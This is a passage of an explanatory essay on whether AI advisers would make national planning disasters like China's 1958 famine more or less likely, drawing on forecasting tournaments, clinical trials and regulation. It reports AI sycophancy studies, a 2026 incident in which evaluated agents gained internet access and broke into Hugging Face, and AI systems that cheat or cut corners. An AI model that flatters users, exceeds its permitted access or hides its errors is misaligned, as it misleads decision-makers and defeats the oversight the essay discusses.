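The last two differences are small enough to be due to chance, and four of the ten professionals still beat every bot in the summer. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) thinks language models are now close to the best human forecasters, after writing a year earlier that they could not compete with them. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company, but the Metaculus results support the same conclusion.

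Some of the claims are much weaker evidence. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) reports meeting a start-up founder who said his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on a prediction market in seven months. Founders whose systems lost money have less reason to talk about their results, so successes are more likely to be reported than failures.

Judging by the ordinary experts in Tetlock's study, matching superforecasters would be a large improvement on the advice that governments usually get.

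### From forecasting questions to national plans

Planning a country's farms is only partly a matter of forecasting. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* points out that the benchmark has only yes-or-no questions, and those resolved so far are mostly short-term. The benchmark also supplies the questions. In Good Judgment's own trials, AI systems that had to write questions wrongly assumed that certain data existed and missed the political context. Song's team had a clear question, how to keep the population under a target, but it would have been more useful to ask whether the target made sense.

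A planner also needs to know what would happen under each of several policies, but will try only one of them. Nobody can check a forecast of China's population under Liang's two-child plan, because China never adopted it nationally. Long plans also combine many forecasts. If a plan depends on ten independent assumptions, each 90% likely to be true, the chance that all ten are true is about 35%.

Even the scoring can go wrong, because it may rely on false official figures. Suppose forecasters in a tournament in the autumn of 1958 had to predict whether China would announce a grain harvest above 300 million tonnes. The right answer was yes, although the real harvest was about 200 million. An AI system trained on questions like this would learn to predict what officials announce, perhaps very accurately, rather than what was harvested.

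Practice is also scarce. A government, for example, may make only one population policy in a generation. A reader commenting on Goldhaber's follow-up post, *Good AI Epistemics as an Offramp from the Intelligence Explosion*, observes that AI systems become superhuman where they can get plenty of data or feedback, as in mathematics and coding, but lag in long-range strategy.

Forecasting skill would still help with the parts of a plan that produce early results. In 1980 a good forecaster might have predicted that couples would marry sooner once officials stopped enforcing late marriage, and could have learned within two years whether that was right.

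### Estimates that bypass officials

Satellite images can show how well crops are growing, and an AI system can use them to estimate the harvest without asking local officials. Even a rough estimate, within 20% of the true harvest, would have exposed Sichuan's claim of double its real harvest, though it might have missed Jilin's exaggeration of 13%.

Such an estimate is useful only if it is independent. The system needs some fields with known harvests to learn how a field's appearance relates to its yield. If officials supply the harvest figures, it will learn their exaggerations too.

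Forecasting systems can also repeat the figures they are given. ForecastBench gives some of them the current market price for a question, and Good Judgment cites the benchmark's own finding that GPT-4.5 mostly copied it. The correlation between its forecasts and the prices was 0.994. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) checked 527 forecasters on ForecastBench and found none that reliably beat the market price, after allowing for the number of tests. The copied forecasts were fairly accurate because the prices were. If a planner gave such a system a false harvest figure, it might well return a similar one, and the planner would take that as confirmation.

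### An adviser with no career to lose

An AI adviser cannot lose its job or go to prison for reporting a bad harvest, a protection that Zhou Enlai and Chen Yun did not have in 1958. It is also cheap, so a minister can get a second opinion on every plan, including from another company's system.

The people who control the adviser do have something to lose, however. Goldhaber's follow-up warns that AI companies will be tempted to train their models not to raise concerns about AI development. A government could likewise train a model not to raise concerns about its grain policy. Sycophancy might also make a system agree with a planner even if nobody intended it to.

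A warning must also change what people do. The leaders at Lushan heard Peng Dehuai's criticism and rejected it. Doctors have less reason to reject a warning, and trials of AI support for doctors show how much difference a warning makes even without political pressure.

Penda Health in Nairobi first offered its clinicians AI advice on request. They used it in only about 60% of visits, according to *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), so Penda rebuilt the tool to run in the background and raise alerts. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of the rebuilt tool at 16 clinics. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients and assigned 103 clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma rather than a medical degree, to work with or without the tool.

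Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, Agweyu and colleagues estimated that the tool reduced the odds of failure by 23%, but the plausible range was from a 45% reduction to an 8% increase. The trial therefore did not show that patients did better with AI. Reviewers found better notes and more appropriate diagnoses and treatment plans in the AI group, but these are surrogate outcomes, like the extra heartbeats in the CAST trial and the reductions in errors that Penda and OpenAI reported in 2025.

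Experts also reviewed 1,000 of the tool's most serious alerts. They judged the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 92% of cases, and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 4%. Clinicians fully followed the advice in only 19.5% of cases, even though nobody faced punishment for following it. The experts considered 72% of the clinicians' decisions about the alerts unjustified.

A smaller trial in a more specialised field had better results. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues (2026) had nine general cardiologists assess the records of 107 patients with suspected inherited heart disease, with or without help from AI. Specialists who did not know which assessments were AI-assisted found clinically significant errors in 13.1% of the AI-assisted ones and 24.3% of the others. The trial used past cases, so it could not show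 whether AI help would have made patients live longer.

The cardiologists also reported that the AI system had probably invented something clinically significant in 6.5% of cases. In one case it concluded that one of two heart measurements must be wrong, when both were right. The patient had been treated between the tests, but the system had no access to that information. A planner's AI adviser could easily make the same kind of mistake about a village whose recent history was missing from the database.

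Other experiments suggest that people often fail to use the information an AI system can provide. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases. Physicians with AI scored 76%, those without it scored 74%, and the AI alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* reports a radiology experiment in which the format of the AI's advice had a large effect overall, but neither a standard answer nor a list of possible diagnoses clearly improved doctors' accuracy.

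More second opinions are not always better. When Wilson combined all 274 bots in the summer tournament, they scored −12.08 against the professionals, far worse than the ten best, which scored −0.26. So a minister who asks many AI systems about a plan still has to know which ones to trust.

### Faster correction

In the early 1970s, an AI system could have combined the London and Northern Ireland studies of babies' sleeping positions, more than thirty years before Gilbert and colleagues did. Even a routine summary with the note "this needs checking" might have saved many lives. This is the most convincing of the historical examples, because the data already existed and no government was suppressing them.

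Constant monitoring is less useful when the data contain no fair comparison. In the 1990s, women who took hormone therapy tended to be healthier to begin with (the healthy adopter effect), so a system monitoring every hospital's records would have produced the wrong answer about the therapy's effects. More records of the same kind would have made that answer look more certain.

Some harms are also too rare or too slow to detect quickly. Agweyu and colleagues report that detecting modest differences in events such as deaths could require more than 100,000 patients. The AI advice in their trial cost about four US cents per patient, or about $4,000 for 100,000 patients, so most of the expense would be in recruiting and following the patients. In population policy, planners would have to wait for a smaller generation to grow up to see how it supports its parents, however much computing power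 they had.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a broader form of this point in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. New knowledge about medicine or economic policy often requires experiments on people, and the burden on society limits how fast anyone can run them. Narayanan and Kapoor also describe how testing on old data can mislead. Epic's tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do when they already suspect an infection.

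### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor expect ordinary safety methods to deal with most AI accidents. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society greatly but over decades and under human control. In their view, organisations adopt AI slowly where mistakes are dangerous, and trust a system with important tasks only after it has performed well on less important ones.

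They recommend methods such as audits, monitoring and fail-safes that put a malfunctioning system into a safe state. They don't think a person should approve every decision, because the approval would become a formality or the organisation would lose out to a less careful competitor. They think companies usually have good reasons to use the methods they recommend. For example, among self-driving car companies, Waymo was cautious and became the leader, while Cruise took more risks and lost its licence.

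Their essay also predicts that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, because much of the remaining error is unavoidable. The tournament results have not refuted this so far, since the AI systems have roughly matched the best human forecasters but not clearly beaten them.

Kapoor and Narayanan also expected companies to take basic precautions, but this expectation has proved less accurate. In 2026 hundreds of OpenAI agents gained internet access during an evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) admit that they had been too confident about precautions. They maintain that their main claims have held up, partly because the agents' behaviour became public while the agents were still far from causing serious harm. The break-in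 was not an honest mistake, but a company that neglects precautions against such break-ins may also neglect precautions against mistakes.

The normal-technology view is most persuasive when an accident is easy to see and to blame on a product. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast car crashes with the harms of social media, which researchers still dispute after years of study. The harms of bad advice on farming or population policy are more like those of social media. Narayanan and Kapoor also leave military AI out of their analysis, so it gives no reason to expect fewer errors in cases like the false report on the Chinese ship's cargo.

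## Reasons to expect larger errors from AI advisers

AI advisers could lead to larger planning disasters than human experts caused. They tend to agree with the people they advise, people may trust them too much, and their worst mistakes may occur where nobody can check for them. Many planners may also rely on the same system and carry out its plans before seeing any results.

### Flattery

China's provincial officials told Mao what he hoped to hear, partly because others had lost their posts for being cautious. In *Before LLM Psychosis, There Was Yes-Man Psychosis*, Wentworth compares agreeable chatbots with such yes-men. Over time, a ruler or chief executive keeps the people who agree and drops those who don't, until everything the leader hears comes through flatterers. Wentworth thinks this is why Vladimir Putin expected the invasion of Ukraine to be over in a few days. Chatbot users do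 something similar when they choose the model that praises their ideas.

One reader objected that a chief executive still sees hard figures on profit, while a chatbot will affirm almost any theory. Another answered that people around a dictator, by contrast, rearrange the world to fit the dictator's beliefs. The faked rice field in Macheng is a good example.

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 AI models endorsed the user's actions 49% more often than people who gave personal advice did. On 2,000 forum posts where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time.

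Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with either a flattering or a more critical AI system. Those who used the flattering system rated themselves about 25% more in the right than those who used the critical one, and were about 10% less willing to make amends. Across the experiments, people trusted the flattering system more and were more inclined to use it again. A warm tone did not clearly change the effect on their judgement, so flattery from a formal adviser could sway people just as much.

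*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) shows that flattery can mislead even a perfectly rational user. Suppose an official thinks there is a 50% chance that the harvest has doubled. A village picked at random has an 80% chance of a record crop if the harvest has doubled, and a 20% chance if it hasn't. Each record crop multiplies the odds of a doubled harvest by four, so three in a row raise the official's confidence to 98%. But if the adviser chose those villages to match the official's hopes, they carry no information about the harvest, and the official has become almost certain without evidence.

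Batista and Griffiths tested this by asking 557 people to find the rule behind the numbers 2-4-6, using further examples supplied by an AI system. The rule was that all the numbers were even, but someone might guess that each number had to be two more than the last. When the examples came from a random list, 29.5% of people found the rule, and on average people became much less confident in their guesses. With OpenAI's GPT-5.1 on its normal settings, only 5.9% found it, and confidence rose slightly. With a version instructed to praise users, 11.8% found it, which was no worse than with the normal version and suggests that the choice of examples did more harm than the compliments. The task was abstract and nothing depended on it, so the effect on a real policy could be weaker or stronger.

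Developers can probably train models to flatter less, but users may like those models less. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), people gave an objective AI system an average of 3.66 for respect and a strongly flattering one 4.47. Telling people about the problem may not be enough either. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested warnings on 2,800 people and found that the warnings changed how people saw the AI but not how much it influenced them.

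### Deference

In 2008 many investors trusted AAA ratings instead of looking at the loans behind them. Automation bias could similarly lead planners to trust AI advice without checking it. The best recent evidence of this bias comes from studies of doctors.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan of 44 physicians who had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o. About 70% of them did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9%, while those given advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases scored 73.3%. Every physician had access to AI advice, so the trial can't show whether flawed advice was worse than none.

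Experts do override some wrong advice. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians questions about skin disease. The physicians then saw an AI system's answer with its sources and decided whether to change their own. In 48 cases the physician was right and the system was wrong.

| Did the physician think a source supported the wrong answer? | Cases | Physician kept the right answer |
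|---|---|---|
| No | 25 | 23 (92%) |
| Yes | 23 | 8 (35%) |

The numbers are small, and the physicians may have been less confident on the questions where the sources looked convincing. But a planner in 1958 would have had a source that seemed to support a false answer, since the harvest reports were official documents.

The AI system helped overall: it led physicians to correct 110 wrong answers and abandon 23 right ones, raising their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. But AI advice does not always correct more errors than it introduces. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), experts assessing tissue samples changed 29 wrong judgements to right ones after AI advice, but changed 38 right ones to wrong. Those 38 were about 7% of the 560 assessments. Time pressure did not make such errors more common, though it seemed to make them larger.

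A favourable average is also less reassuring for a national plan than for a hospital. A hospital makes thousands of separate decisions, so 110 corrections can outweigh 23 new mistakes. But a government may adopt one farming policy for the whole country, and a mistake in that policy can do great harm even if the adviser improves decisions on average.

People don't always defer to AI advice, and how much they defer can change. The clinicians at Penda Health in Nairobi mostly ignored good advice. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians worked with ChatGPT-5.1, whose advice again contained deliberate errors in half the cases. Physicians who also saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating of each answer scored 7.6 points higher. But the ratings were averages from three other AI models, so they would be less useful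 for a mistake that all the models shared.

Feedback may be a stronger protection. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people hold a series of conversations with an AI system about science, logic and probability. The researchers told the system which answer to defend, so that it was always right, always wrong or right half the time. The table shows how often people accepted its answer to a later question.

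| | System had always been right | System had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|
| People learned the correct answer each time | 67% | 21% |
| People did not learn it | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, people did not learn to distrust a system that had never been right. When people did get feedback, it was clear and came after each conversation, whereas a population planner might wait twenty years for feedback that clear.

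### Prestige from other fields

Qian Xuesen and Song Jian both worked on missiles, which gave weight to Qian's estimate of rice yields and Song's population projections. AI systems may gain the same kind of authority from mathematics, where in 2026 they solved some of the most famous open problems. But a program called a proof checker can verify every step of a proof written in the right formal language, and nothing comparable exists for a farming policy.

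Jones and colleagues offer some evidence that an adviser's good record makes people easier to mislead. After giving four correct answers, the AI system persuaded people to accept a false answer to the last question in 23 of 24 trials. When only half its earlier answers had been correct, it succeeded in 15 of 21. Both shares are high partly because each person had felt unsure about the last question. In another of their experiments, people accepted 83% of an AI system's answers and 65% of a human adviser's, and a good record helped the AI system more than it helped the human.

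However, the later questions were of the same kind as the earlier ones, so this does not show that people who trust an adviser on mathematics will also trust it on policy. The careers of Qian and Song are better evidence of that, but only for human experts. Jones and colleagues also found that people relied heavily on AI advice from the start and lost trust only when they saw it fail, so famous proofs may add little to the trust that many people already have in AI.

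People can reasonably place some trust in an AI's advice because it can prove hard theorems, since a system with that ability is less likely to make a mistake in arithmetic or logic. But Song's mistakes were in his assumptions and his target, and a proof checker would have found no errors in his equations.

### Errors people cannot see

An AI system that cheats or cuts corners will often do so on easy tasks too, where users can catch it. A system that tries honestly but isn't good enough for the hardest questions gives less warning. It does well on everything people can check, so they come to trust it, and it makes its mistakes on questions where a wrong answer looks as good as a right one. Chernobyl's good record in normal operation was misleading in the same way.

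*Superintelligent AI will make mistakes* (2025) argues that more capable systems will keep making mistakes because they take on harder problems. Suppose an old system gets 10% of moderately hard problems and 50% of very hard problems wrong, while a new system gets 1% and 10% wrong, respectively. If people gave the old system only the moderately hard problems and give the new one only the very hard ones, the error rate stays at 10%, but fewer people can spot the errors.

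This argument assumes that people will hand over harder problems as soon as the system can attempt them, but they could choose not to. Harder problems also aren't always more dangerous, since a failed proof hurts nobody. The argument applies best where competition or impatience pushes planners to use each new system at the limit of its ability.

Asking the same question again can expose a mistake, but only if the system's errors are partly random. *The Hot Mess of AI* measures how random they are by splitting a system's total error into bias, the consistent part, and variance, the rest:

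error = bias² + variance

The paper defines "error-incoherence" as variance divided by total error. A score of 0 means the system makes the same mistake every time, and a score near 1 means its mistakes are almost entirely inconsistent.

The researchers gave several 2025 models the same questions and coding tasks, usually at least 30 times each. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the random share of its error. The effect of model size was mixed. Within one family, larger models were more consistent on easy questions but about as consistent or less so on the hardest.

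If this is right, it is partly good news for planners. Suppose a system gives the wrong answer to a yes-or-no question 20% of the time, at random. Asking five times and taking the majority answer cuts the error rate to about 6%. If the system is consistently wrong on 20% of questions, asking five times changes nothing. In the paper's test, averaging more answers reduced the variance but not the bias. But the researchers point out that real-world actions are often irreversible, so a government can't run five farming policies on the same country and take the average.

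*Anthropic's “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* objects that error-incoherence measures the share of a system's error that comes from inconsistency, not how much error there is. A system that is almost never wrong can therefore score close to 1, while a broken one that always gives the same answer scores 0. The critique adds that in most of the experiments, larger models were at least as consistent as smaller ones. It is harsher about the blog summary by Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026). In the comments, the research team accepted that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of the writing overstated what the results meant for alignment.

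*the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts the basic finding but argues that the measure combines failures with different causes and remedies. The choice of questions may also explain part of the result, because a long argument could make any of several answers to some questions seem plausible, whichever model is answering. The evidence that long tasks produce less consistent errors is reasonably good, but the evidence about more capable models is weak. Either way, the historical disasters came mostly from consistent false beliefs, which asking the same question repeatedly would not have exposed.

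### One adviser and many plans

In the size formula, harm depends on how many people an error reaches and how long it lasts. Suppose 1,000 counties each have their own adviser, with a 1% chance a year of disastrous advice. If the advisers err independently, about ten counties fail in a typical year, and the other 990 can send them food. If all the counties use one adviser with the same 1% chance, nothing happens in most years, but about once a century every county fails together. The average number of failures is the same, but when the shared adviser errs, no county is left to help the others. LTCM's imitators created a similar danger by crowding into the same trades.

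Using several companies' models helps less if the models make the same mistakes. *The Hot Mess of AI* cites research suggesting that models make more similar errors as they become more capable.

An AI adviser's speed can expose more people to an error before anyone corrects it. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) warns that when AI agents work inside a business process, a wrong judgement can carry through a plan's execution and evaluation into the next plan. An AI system could revise a country's grain orders every week but would not see a harvest until autumn, by which time it might have issued fifty sets of orders based on the same false assumption.

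One advantage of a shared adviser is that once someone finds an error, the developer can correct it for every user at once, whereas new advice on babies' sleeping positions had to reach millions of parents separately.

### A leader in 1958 with an AI adviser

Suppose a Chinese leader in the autumn of 1958 had a present-day AI adviser that knew modern agronomy but nothing about what happened after that year. Its only information about the harvest came from official reports, which put the national total at 375 million tonnes. The real figure was about 200 million. Suppose also that each of China's 650 million people needed 300 kg of grain a year for food, seed and animal feed, or 195 million tonnes in all.

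An adviser that accepts the reports calculates a surplus of 180 million tonnes, when the real surplus is 5 million. It recommends that farmers plant less grain and that the state collect and export more. The leader then mentions that grain collection has fallen by 15%. Given the reported harvest of 375 million tonnes, the most likely explanation is that peasants are hiding grain, so the adviser recommends a search. Its reasoning is sound at every step, and it can cite an official document for every figure. The leader reaches roughly the same conclusions as Mao did, but with more confidence and a more detailed plan.

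An adviser that doubts the reports can easily reject the most extravagant ones, such as the rice record from Macheng. The national total is harder to reject because it works out at about 2.9 tonnes per hectare, which farmers in many countries now exceed. The adviser can only point out that yields have supposedly almost doubled in a year, and that the officials behind the total also passed on the impossible records. It doesn't know the real harvest, so it tells the leader that the surplus could be anything from almost nothing to 180 million tonnes. It recommends planting the usual area and sending people from outside each province to weigh the grain in randomly chosen villages.

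That advice could have saved many lives. Farmers stopped sowing grain on 12 million hectares in 1959. At that year's average yield, the land would have produced about 18 million tonnes, and Yang Jisheng calculates that about 10 million tonnes would have prevented the deaths. But the extra grain would have helped only if the state had left it in the villages, so an honest count of the harvest would have mattered even more than planting the land.

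Whether an AI adviser challenges inflated harvest reports may depend on what the leader asks. A current model would probably raise doubts if asked whether the reports were plausible. But Mao asked officials in Xushui how they would eat so much grain, and a model that took this question at face value might just suggest uses for the grain.

The leader also has to keep an adviser who raises doubts. When Mao removed Peng Dehuai in 1959, the other leaders at Lushan at least knew what Peng had said. A leader who disliked an AI adviser's doubts could privately switch to a more agreeable one, and nobody else would know that the first had objected.

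## Which remedies worked, and whether they fit AI

Most people who use an AI adviser will not know which of its plans contains a serious mistake, so they need ways to catch errors in any of them. After past disasters, people learned to try plans on a few people first, measure results independently, protect those who object, and limit reliance on untested models. Each of these remedies can be adapted for AI.

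### Trying a plan on a few people first

A pilot limits the harm a bad plan can do, and if it includes a fair comparison, it can also show that the plan is bad. The medical trials are the best evidence for this, since they ended treatments that doctors had trusted for years. The AI version is staged deployment, in which a system first advises a few users and reaches more only if the results are good. Self-driving cars developed this way. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor write that the process took over two decades because safety limited how much each round of driving could expand on the last.

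Suppose a government tries an AI system's farming plan in one county, then in 10, 100 and 1,000, waiting for a harvest before each expansion. A plan that fails at its first harvest harms one county instead of 1,000, and a good plan still reaches all of them in the fourth year.

A pilot that goes well is much weaker evidence about rare disasters. If each piece of advice has a probability p of causing a disaster, the chance of seeing none in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3 ÷ n. So 300 cases without a disaster rule out only rates above about 1 in 100, with 95% confidence. Ruling out rates above 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 cases without a disaster.

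Testing a plan with a small pilot relies on later cases resembling the early ones. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which misbehaved in long conversations, a use its developers evidently had not expected. LTCM's trades were fairly safe while few firms made them, so a small pilot would have missed the risk that arose when many did. The rice field in Macheng was also a kind of pilot, but the officials who ran it needed it to succeed.

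### Sen's thesis on famine

Amartya Sen's work on famine contains the best-known argument for letting outsiders check on planners. *Democracy as a Universal Value* (Sen, 1999) argues that no substantial famine has ever occurred in an independent democracy with a relatively free press. Newspapers report hunger even if officials deny it, and elections give the government a reason to act. India's last major famine was in 1943, under British rule. In China, which had no opposition parties or free press, the government left the policies behind the famine uncorrected for three years.

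Besley and Burgess (2002) provide some of the best evidence for this mechanism because they compared states within one democracy. When food production fell or floods damaged crops, Indian state governments increased food and relief spending more where newspaper circulation was higher and elections held politicians more accountable.

Comparisons between countries mostly link democracy to less famine. *Famine Mortality, Rational Political Inactivity, and International Food Aid* (Plümper and Neumayer, 2007) studied 130 countries from 1972 to 2000 and found that famine deaths were lower in democracies but still possible. Of the 22 famines the World Peace Foundation counted in Africa since independence, 13 occurred in closed autocracies, eight in autocracies that held elections, and one in an electoral democracy. These counts alone don't give the risk under each type of government, because democracies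 were less common.

Critics have proposed several counterexamples, including the Indian state of Bihar. Official records there show 1 extra death per thousand people in 1966 and 3.5 in 1967, or roughly 50,000 and 175,000 extra deaths in a population of about 50 million, though demographers doubt the records. Plümper and Neumayer describe how the state government avoided declaring a famine before an election, while the central government at first refused to accept how serious the crisis was. Most of the grain that eventually arrived came from the United States.

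Malawi had a famine in 2002, three years after an election that international observers judged substantially free and fair. In *The Malawi 2002 Famine*, Rubin (2008) mainly blames the government's poor relations with the foreign donors it depended on. Estimates of the deaths range from a few hundred to 85,000. Malawi had private newspapers, but the government controlled the only nationwide radio stations.

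Some disputes are about what counts as a democracy. Crooked Timber's *Sen on famines and democracy* (2005) argues that Zimbabwe under Robert Mugabe counted as one for the purposes of Sen's theory, since its newspapers, though harassed, would still have reported a famine. Defenders of the theory could reply that Zimbabwe was not a real democracy, but if they say this about every counterexample, no evidence could refute the theory.

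The absolute version of Sen's claim is therefore doubtful, but the weaker claim that open criticism keeps famines much smaller is well supported. Bihar had 3.5 extra deaths per thousand people in its worst year, while China had about 15 per thousand a year for three years.

A free press is also better at exposing sudden starvation than constant hunger. In *Does Democracy Avert Famine?*, Massing (2003) reported that about 350 million Indians went to bed hungry while the government held a surplus of more than 50 million tons of grain.

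For an AI adviser, the equivalent is to check its claims against data that neither it nor the planner supplied. Someone should also record its predictions before the plan starts, so nobody can adjust them later. The results of the check have to reach people who can make the planner change course, which for a government usually means publishing them.

### Protecting people who object

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner flew into a mountain in Virginia because its crew had descended too early, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

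In 1976 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and NASA set up a confidential system for reporting such incidents. Pilots, controllers and others send reports to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the lessons. The FAA generally waives penalties for an accidental violation if the person reports it within ten days. This gives people a reason to report mistakes they might otherwise want to hide, as Chinese officials did in 1959.

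The nuclear industry learned a similar lesson from the accident at Three Mile Island. Eighteen months earlier, a relief valve had stuck open at another American plant, Davis-Besse, and operators there had made a similar mistake. The warning never reached the operators at Three Mile Island. After the accident, American power companies founded an institute to share such experience.

Fatal airline crashes have since become much rarer, but it is hard to say how much reporting contributed, because aircraft and cockpit warnings also improved. Reports are voluntary, so they show what can go wrong but not how often it does.

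Reporting systems did not prevent the two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX in 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. According to Kroll and colleagues, Boeing told regulators that a new subsystem's good record in a military tanker was enough evidence that it was safe. The version in the 737 MAX differed in important ways, and nobody told the pilots. Kroll and colleagues recommend appointing senior safety staff and rewarding "curmudgeons" who look relentlessly for faults. They also warn that organisations can carry out safety procedures for their own sake without reducing risk.

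The equivalent for AI is a second adviser or a human reviewer who can stop a plan, as Frances Kelsey could stop thalidomide. A second AI system helps less if it shares the first one's false beliefs. Suppose a reviewer whose errors are independent of the first system's catches 90 of every 100 dangerous plans. If 50 of those 100 plans rest on a false belief that both systems share, the reviewer misses all 50 and catches 45 of the others, so 55 get through instead of 10.

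Objections also need a record that the planner can't erase, or a leader could quietly switch to a more agreeable adviser.

### Limits on trusting a model

After the 2008 crisis, American regulators tried to limit banks' reliance on untested models. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance known as SR 11-7. It advised banks to have models tested by people who had not built them, compare predictions with results, and keep a list of every model in use.

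It is hard to show that this guidance made banks safer, because regulators raised capital requirements in the same period. The guidance did not prevent every failure. In January 2012 JPMorgan Chase approved a new value-at-risk model for a London portfolio that was exceeding its limits, and the new model roughly halved the reported risk. The portfolio lost about $6 billion. The bank later found that staff had been copying data between spreadsheets by hand and that one formula divided by a sum instead of an average.

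The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with the OCC and a third agency, replaced SR 11-7 in April 2026 but keeps the idea of "effective challenge". Challengers need expertise, independence and enough standing in the bank to get a model changed. Banks should generally validate a model before first using it, and should consider whether several models depend on the same assumptions or data. Checking for shared assumptions and data addresses the danger of many planners sharing one AI adviser.

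However, the guidance is not enforceable, and regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. It also excludes generative and agentic AI because they are new and changing quickly. An opinion article, American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, argues that SR 11-7 addressed the risk of using bad models, while its replacement also recognises the risk of not using models. Both risks are real, and the clinicians in Nairobi who ignored mostly good advice are an example of the second.

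For AI, the equivalent is a safety case, which Shah and colleagues define as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe. A safety case for a farming adviser should list its permitted uses, the data it depends on, what would happen if those data were false, and the results that would make its users stop using it. With a safety case, Song Jian's team would have had to defend its assumption that fertility could stay at 3.0 for a century. The argument can still be wrong, so someone independent has to look for flaws in it.

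### DeepMind's four safeguards

Shah and colleagues also list four safeguards against AI mistakes: making the system more capable, avoiding its use where the stakes are extreme, adding "shields" that verify its actions are safe, and deploying it in stages. The table applies each safeguard to the human disasters, with the planner in place of the AI system.

| Safeguard | Where it would probably have helped | Where it would have done little |
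|---|---|---|
| Better capabilities | The one-child policy, if planners had predicted how families would respond | The famine after Lushan, when the leaders already knew why officials lied |
| No use where stakes are extreme | Untested farming methods across all of China | Front sleeping, which nobody thought was dangerous |
| Checks on each action | Grain collection, if every village had kept a minimum ration | Heart drugs, since each prescription would have passed a check based on accepted medicine |
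| Staged deployment | Close planting, and steroids for head injury | LTCM, whose trades became more dangerous as other firms copied them |

The simplest safeguard is to keep AI away from decisions with extreme stakes, but this only works if people recognise the stakes. The planners of the Chernobyl test didn't, because they thought it was an electrical matter. Someone still has to make those decisions, such as setting a grain quota, and that person may make more mistakes than the AI system would.

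An automatic check can work even when nobody understands why something is going wrong. After the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part, American markets introduced new circuit breakers that pause trading when prices move too far. But stopping is not always safe. At Chernobyl the emergency shutdown helped destroy the reactor, so a useful check would have had to stop the crew earlier, when they were withdrawing the control rods.

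### Current rules for high-stakes use

Bank regulators published some of the most detailed recent advice on high-stakes AI. In November 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) issued a framework for examining how banks use "super intelligence", its current term for AI. OCC (2026) suggests stricter controls as the possible consequences of failure grow, regardless of how advanced the technology is. A simple program that can make payments may therefore need more control than a sophisticated one that only drafts internal documents. AI helped to prepare the framework, and a person reviewed, edited and approved it.

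Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes the two main forms of human control. A person either approves an output before anyone uses it, or monitors the system with the authority and practical ability to intervene. Banks may also consider whether a decision can be reversed. Like the April guidance, the framework sets no enforceable standards. Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026) reports that state regulators, who supervise about 79% of American banks, have their own list of questions and risk tiers for examiners.

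Other rules are binding but leave out many of the most dangerous uses. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires that people be able to override or stop "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, credit and policing. The Act does not classify national economic planning as high-risk, and it exempts military systems. The rules for high-risk systems were due to take effect in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay. A White House memorandum of April 2025 required federal agencies to test high-impact AI before using it and to provide human oversight, but did not cover national security systems.

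AI developers also set conditions on the use of their models. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 barred customers from automating high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas without human review. Anthropic's policy of September 2025 required a qualified professional to review advice in fields such as law and medicine. That requirement applied only to consumer products, so it probably would not have covered a ministry's internal planning tool.

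These rules mostly protect individuals from a bad decision about a loan, a job or a treatment. They offer much less protection against a national plan that could harm everyone at once, or against military uses like those in the war with Iran.

### One-off decisions, emergencies and slow harms

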